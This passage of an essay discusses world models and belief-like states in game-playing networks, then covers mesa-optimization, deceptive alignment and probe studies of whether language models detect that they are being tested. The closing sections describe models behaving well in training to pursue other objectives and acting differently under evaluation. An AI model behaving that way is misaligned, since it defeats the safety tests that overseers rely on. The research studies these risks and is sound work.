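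### What follows for an agent with a single goal

Harwood and colleagues calculated how much an optimal agent's behaviour reveals about its environment when it has only one reward function. An observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which action is best in each state. If there are *n* states and *m* actions, the observer gains exactly

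*n* log₂ *m* bits

of information about the environment. The reward function can be almost anything, as long as it depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere.

In the proof, a policy assigns one of *m* actions to each of *n* states, so there are *mⁿ* possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all environments. Exact ties are negligibly rare, so learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to 1/*mⁿ* of the total.

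In an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues tested, with 20 states and 5 actions, this gives about 46 bits. The transition table has 1,900 free numbers, so 46 bits determine very little of it. Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour needs. The term is generous, because a list of 20 actions, one for each state, contains exactly the same amount of information, and an agent could follow the list without knowing anything else about the environment. The result covers only optimal agents that have no memory and always take the same action in the same state.

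Letcher and colleagues' result that one goal can be enough in environments without chance does not contradict this, because they start from Q-values, while Harwood and colleagues start from actions. Q-values are precise numbers, so they can capture differences in value between states that are too small to ever affect which action is best. To recover the dynamics from one goal, the agent's errors must be smaller than such differences, and training for reward does little to make the agent that precise.

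None of these theorems therefore shows that an agent with a single goal must learn a full transition model. Such an agent only has to distinguish good actions from bad ones. If researchers find that it has learned more than that, something other than these theorems must explain it, such as the network's limited size or a design that makes some solutions easy to learn.

The Sokoban agent is a borderline case between training on one goal and training on many. It has one reward function, but every level has its own walls, boxes and targets. The rule for pushing a box stays the same while the destinations change, so training on many levels resembles training on many goals. This may be partly why the agent learned the rule in a general form.

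The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. It does not apply to Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out again. Chess and Othello also break this assumption, since pawns cannot move backwards and discs stay on the board. A more direct test would be to train identical networks, some on Sokoban levels with fixed targets and others on levels with varied targets, and compare how much of the transition rule appears in their weights.

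## Whether these internal states count as beliefs

Richens and colleagues recovered probabilities from an agent's choices between two options. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief in a similar way, from the bets the person would accept. This similarity may suggest that the agent believes what researchers recover from it, and that Othello-GPT believes the disc on D4 is black. The technical term "belief state" doesn't settle whether they have beliefs, because it only refers to a probability distribution.

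The case for speaking of beliefs rests on five premises, where X stands for some fact, such as who owns a disc:

1. The network carries information about X.
2. It uses that information to choose its output.
3. The information can be wrong, and then it misleads the network.
4. Nobody specified X in the training targets or the reward.
5. Information that a network uses, and that can mislead it, is a belief.

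If these premises are all true, the network has a belief about X that nobody specified. Experiments can test all of them except the one about what a belief is, which is philosophical. That premise is easy to overlook because the others already sound like a description of believing.

### The evidence for each premise

Probes give good evidence that all three game-playing networks carry information, but carrying information does little by itself to show that a network represents anything. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, yet the pond does not represent the word.

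The evidence that these agents use their internal states comes from experiments that edited those states. The edits changed the moves of Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent as predicted. For AlphaZero, the edits covered a set of puzzle themes, and McGrath and colleagues did not edit the concepts they had decoded.

It is harder to test whether these states can be wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests looking for evidence by shifting the activations so that the probe's reading is closer to the truth, then checking whether the network does better. Bush and colleagues came close to this in Sokoban, where editing the agent's plan let it solve levels that it otherwise failed. The Othello researchers did the reverse, changing the network's correct internal board to an incorrect one, and its predictions followed the incorrect board.

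False information can therefore mislead Othello-GPT, but in this case the researchers inserted it. False information that arose without such intervention could explain only a minority of the illegal chess moves that Balogh and Jelasity forced, since most were also illegal on the decoded board.

For some of AlphaZero's concepts, it isn't clear what would count as an error. The standard for "king safety" was Stockfish's formula, and a network can depart from that formula without being wrong about anything. Whether the opponent threatens mate is a matter of fact, so the network's representation of that threat is a better candidate for a belief.

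The claim that nobody specified the content is true only in a limited sense. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, claim that a language model never learns a distinction that doesn't help it predict the next word. If so, the training task would indirectly determine everything the model learns. This is probably too strong for networks in general, since Ravichander and colleagues found that their networks kept track of a letter that had no bearing on the task. But legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of the discs, so someone training a network to predict those moves could have foreseen that it would need information about the board, even though nobody specified the board as something to learn.

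| Premise | AlphaZero: "the opponent threatens mate" | Othello-GPT: "the disc on D4 is mine" | Sokoban agent: "a box will go right from here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses it | Untested for this concept | Yes | Yes |
| Can be wrong and misled | Untested | Yes, after edits | Yes, and correcting a plan helped |
| Nobody specified it | Yes, though the search's moves favour learning it | Yes, though legal moves depend on it | Yes, though the design supplied the grid |

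### What philosophers require of a belief

In 1929, Ramsey described the most basic kind of belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". Such a map can be incomplete or wrong, but it has to guide what its owner does. Othello-GPT has a map of the board, but it is less clear whether it steers, because the version trained on random games predicts both players' moves, favours neither player and has no target position. It meets Ramsey's standard if predicting moves counts as steering.

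For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by taking what he called the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. This standard does not require looking inside the system, and Dennett held that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has beliefs. One of his examples is a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of the program contained that thought.

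The intentional stance predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. It works well for AlphaZero, since an opponent does well to assume that the program wants to win and can see the threats on the board. It also helps predict failures. For example, saying that KataGo "thinks its ring of stones is safe" correctly predicts that the program won't defend the ring. The stance adds almost nothing for Othello-GPT, because "it predicts legal moves" forecasts the output just as well without mentioning desires.

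The usual objection to Dennett's standard is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts a person's. Anyone who denies that the machine has beliefs must therefore consider how a system works inside, which probes and edits can help investigate in trained agents.

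Harding's 2023 paper on representation in language processing sets conditions for the inside. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise them, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- *Information:* the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the network uses the pattern in the right way to perform its task.
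- *Misrepresentation:* the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

Philosophers disagree about whether the ability to misrepresent should be a separate condition for an internal state to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark them wrongly.

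Harding's conditions are for representation, though, and belief plausibly requires more. A car's cruise control carries information about speed, uses it to adjust the engine, and makes the car go too fast if the sensor reads low. It meets all the conditions, but few people would say it believes the car is going 60.

### Four criteria for belief in a network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a fuller standard. They have language models in mind, and look for an internal mark of whether a sentence is true. The mark is more belief-like the better it meets these criteria:

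- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs should be consistent with one another, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to logical combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should tend to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it determines its output.

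Each criterion excludes something the others let through. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When the philosophers added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that accompanied truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent as one that tracks "this is true".

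The criteria give a mixed result for Othello-GPT. The decoded board is accurate, and edits to it show that the network uses it. It is also coherent in one respect, because the network trained on random games treats two move sequences that lead to the same board almost identically. But coherence also covers logical combinations. The network has a state for each square, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it can combine these states to represent "D4 or E4 is mine" without settling which square is.

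Whether Othello-GPT's representation of the board is uniform depends partly on how researchers label the discs. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's test, a representation is not uniform if the direction for "true" flips from one subject to another. Othello-GPT's representation passes this test when the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours", but not when they are labeled "black" and "white".

The two philosophers accept something like this. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to us, and expect its application to change as methods improve. They also reject the common argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. The goal of training does not determine how a network achieves it. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing and not for knowing the truth, yet we track the truth in some matters because it helps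 us reproduce.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz also prefer degrees to a yes or no, though their subject is understanding and not belief. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* is having one internal feature for many appearances of the same thing, such as a bridge described in different languages.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* is connecting features into facts and, in its dynamic form, updating them as the world changes.
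- *Principled understanding* is replacing a stock of memorised cases with a procedure that generates them.

Othello-GPT is their main example of dynamic state-of-the-world understanding. Their example of principled understanding, the highest level, is a small transformer trained on addition that wraps round at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised its training examples, then learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, which gives the right answer even for sums it had never seen. By this measure, the Sokoban agent arguably reaches the highest level too, because its weights extend a route the same way wherever the box stands, whereas Othello-GPT's rule for captures after A4 applies at only one place.

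A single network can have several grades of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. They compare the output to the verdict of a large committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. It is therefore risky to infer from one well-understood circuit that the whole system understands, because shallower rules may override that circuit.

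Millière and Buckner are more cautious about how far the Othello result extends, though they don't question whether Othello-GPT uses its model of the board. They read the experiments as "tentative evidence" that transformers can acquire world models, at least in toy domains. A model of the real world would take far more resources to learn, and they see no guarantee that text contains enough information for it or that training favours it strongly enough.

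### Three grounds for doubt

Even for Othello, the content is very narrow. It covers 64 squares, each with three possible states, and depends only on the list of moves. Beckmann and Queloz call it a "fruit fly" experiment. Narrowness does not rule out belief, since a simple animal may have beliefs about only a few things, but calling the internal state a belief explains little more than calling it a record of the board.

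The lack of integration is a more serious objection to calling these states beliefs. Someone who believes that it's raining can combine that belief with others and use it for new purposes, such as choosing a coat, explaining a wet street or reassuring a gardener. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board only to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues gave a similar network new tasks based on the board, its previous training helped with some and not with others. The Sokoban agent's states are slightly more integrated, because two parts of its plan affect each other. Editing its own planned route changed what it did with a box.

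The remaining doubt is that the labels may come only from the person interpreting the model. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to finding jet streams in a climate simulation. A classifier with enough built-in information about weather could find them even if no variable in the program stood for one, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. The board may be present in Othello-GPT only in this sense.

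Beckmann and Queloz offer three replies. First, a linear probe can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple form. Second, the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, which mirrors the layout of the board. Third, editing the stored board changes the network's moves. The third reply is by far the strongest. Simple storage makes the board easy for us to find but doesn't make it a representation. They also did not test whether the network uses the layout.

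Edits also limit how we can interpret the internal states. If we swapped the labels "mine" and "empty", we would predict the wrong moves after an edit. However, the same transcripts could describe a bank of 64 switches that flip one another between two positions. Training on them would produce an identical network, and every edit would have the same effect. The experiments therefore support the claim that Othello-GPT represents something with the structure of an Othello board, but not the further claim that it represents discs.

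Some philosophers would answer that training gives the activations a function, just as natural selection gives the heart one. Beckmann and Queloz cite this view. If training kept a direction because it indicated that the player owns square D4, then activating it when the opponent owns D4 is an error, regardless of what an observer calls it. The account works less well for information that the network doesn't use, such as the state of a square that it tracks only because of circuit sharing.

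### Is a plan a belief or an intention?

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes beliefs from intentions with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's record doesn't match, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it is supposed to fit the world, while an intention is like the list because the world is supposed to end up fitting it.

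The arrows in the Sokoban agent's plan could be beliefs about the route it will take or intentions to take it. Researchers labelled the arrows with what the agent later did, and either a forecast or a decision would match those labels. Two results favour intention. Changing the arrows often changed the agent's route, and probes still decoded routes after researchers removed the player. The agent also redrew its route in response to a new wall, but this doesn't rule out intention, because people usually drop a plan once they see that it can't work.

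Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) adds that intentions resist reconsideration, so we don't reopen every decision when something changes. The Sokoban agent sometimes kept its old route after researchers had opened a shortcut. This resembles the stability Bratman describes, though the network may simply be unable to revise a finished route.

The negative values that spread back from walls and erase routes are better candidates for belief. On a square several steps from a wall, such a value works like a record that going this way leads nowhere. That fact isn't visible on the square and isn't a training target, and the record can be wrong. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed a negative value at a wall to a positive one, the network kept a route that went straight through the wall because its record was wrong.

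The argument for unspecified beliefs therefore leads to different conclusions about different parts of the same agent. By that argument, the arrows are closer to an unspecified intention, and the blocked routes are something like a belief, though a narrow and short-lived one. The rule for pushing boxes is in the weights, stays the same from level to level, and resembles a skill more than an opinion about the current board.

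### What the games support about learned optimisation

The distinction between belief and intention matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers want. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that training can produce a system that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. They call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, the label Taufeeque and colleagues applied to the Sokoban agent. Training rewards only the system's behaviour, so its objective might match the reward during training and diverge from it later.

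The claim that training can produce internal search is separate from the claim that the search can serve an objective nobody chose. The Sokoban findings support a modest version of the first claim, because the agent learned to generate and reject routes without a built-in planning component.

The findings give much less support to the claim about objectives. Researchers have found channels that mark the targets, but no stored score for a whole plan. Strictly, the agent doesn't fit the definition, because nobody has found an explicit objective that it uses to compare plans.

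One test gave a small sign of a gap between the reward and what the network selects. The reward favours the shortest route, but the network selects whichever route connects first. Training had produced this rule as a stand-in for shortness. It picks the shortest route in ordinary levels, but it did not in the test with two half-finished routes. This is a flaw in how the network finds routes, and the agent still took the box to the target.

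A different objective would show up differently. Suppose every target in training was beside a wall, and the agent had learned to push boxes to squares beside walls. In a level with a target in the open, it would skilfully push the box to a square beside a wall instead. None of the Sokoban experiments described here tested for this.

The most worrying case that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective afterwards. They argue that this requires an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, some model of the fact that training is selecting the system, and an expectation that the selection will end. The game-playing networks provide no evidence about these conditions, because nothing in a Sokoban level or a list of Othello moves could teach a network the difference between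 training and use. Language models have text to learn it from, including descriptions of AI systems and how people test them.

### Probes for whether a model registers a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would with ordinary users. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested. Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the answer, so researchers have used probes instead.

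In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct questions about whether it was being evaluated, paired with the answers "yes" and "no". They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a probe. On a separate set of prompts, the probe had a 0.816 probability of rating a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for guessing, 0.584 for classifying by prompt length, and 0.517 for a random direction.

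The probe also classified many prompts from existing deception tests as tests, ranging from 37% in one set to all of them in another. The model therefore seems to represent another distinction that no one explicitly trained it to make.

The evidence that the model uses this representation was poor. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to hide its abilities on a quiz about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt restored 83%. The researchers suspect that the model does not use the representation to hide its abilities. It had little need to, since the instruction already told it to do badly. Steering with an unrelated direction, for cute Japanese emoticons, restored about 22%, nearly as much as the best relevant direction.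 Some of the recovery may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way at all.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of probe to models of different sizes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) describes that result as a power law across models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, but questions what such probes detect. Test prompts usually have multiple-choice options or a fixed layout, and ordinary requests usually don't, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format.

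To separate the two, Devbunova had another model rewrite real chat requests as benchmark questions. She also used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests that look like conversation. The table gives the share of prompts that a probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

| How the probe learned | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings used as tests | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
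|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks against chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Both formats on both sides | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A probe trained in the usual way detected format rather than tone. It still classified almost all chat requests as ordinary after they were rewritten in formal, academic language. Devbunova concludes only that this kind of probe fails to isolate awareness of tests, not that models lack that awareness.

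She takes the second row as evidence that the probe learned the real distinction, which may be too generous. All the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and all the tests from other datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the source. The perfect score on dialogue openings is suspicious for the same reason, since the first line of an everyday conversation gives little sign that it belongs to a test.

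The objection applies less to how Nguyen and colleagues trained their probes, because each training pair differed only in the answer. But they also noticed that the probe classified ordinary requests resembling benchmark maths problems as tests. Closely matched training pairs therefore do not guarantee that a probe will ignore format on new prompts.

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six open models, the probe at the best layer separated real chats from an honesty benchmark with a score above 0.7. The chats and the benchmark also differ in format, so Devbunova's objection applies. In a family of models with published intermediate versions, the separation was present before any training to follow instructions.

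Another language model judged the models' written answers to the honesty benchmark and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, and the correlation was mostly no stronger than for a random direction. But pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side made models mention tests more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

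This meets the condition of use in a weak sense, since the direction can affect what a model writes, but it is poor evidence of belief. Beckmann and Queloz recall an experiment in which researchers greatly amplified a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model said it was the bridge. A direction derived from the words "AI evaluator" could similarly make a model write about evaluators, whether or not it had detected that it was being tested. It matters more whether the direction changes how a model behaves under test. Devbunova cites work by Hua and colleagues, who found such a direction and suppressed the test-specific behaviour by removing it, but they had deliberately trained their model to behave differently in tests.
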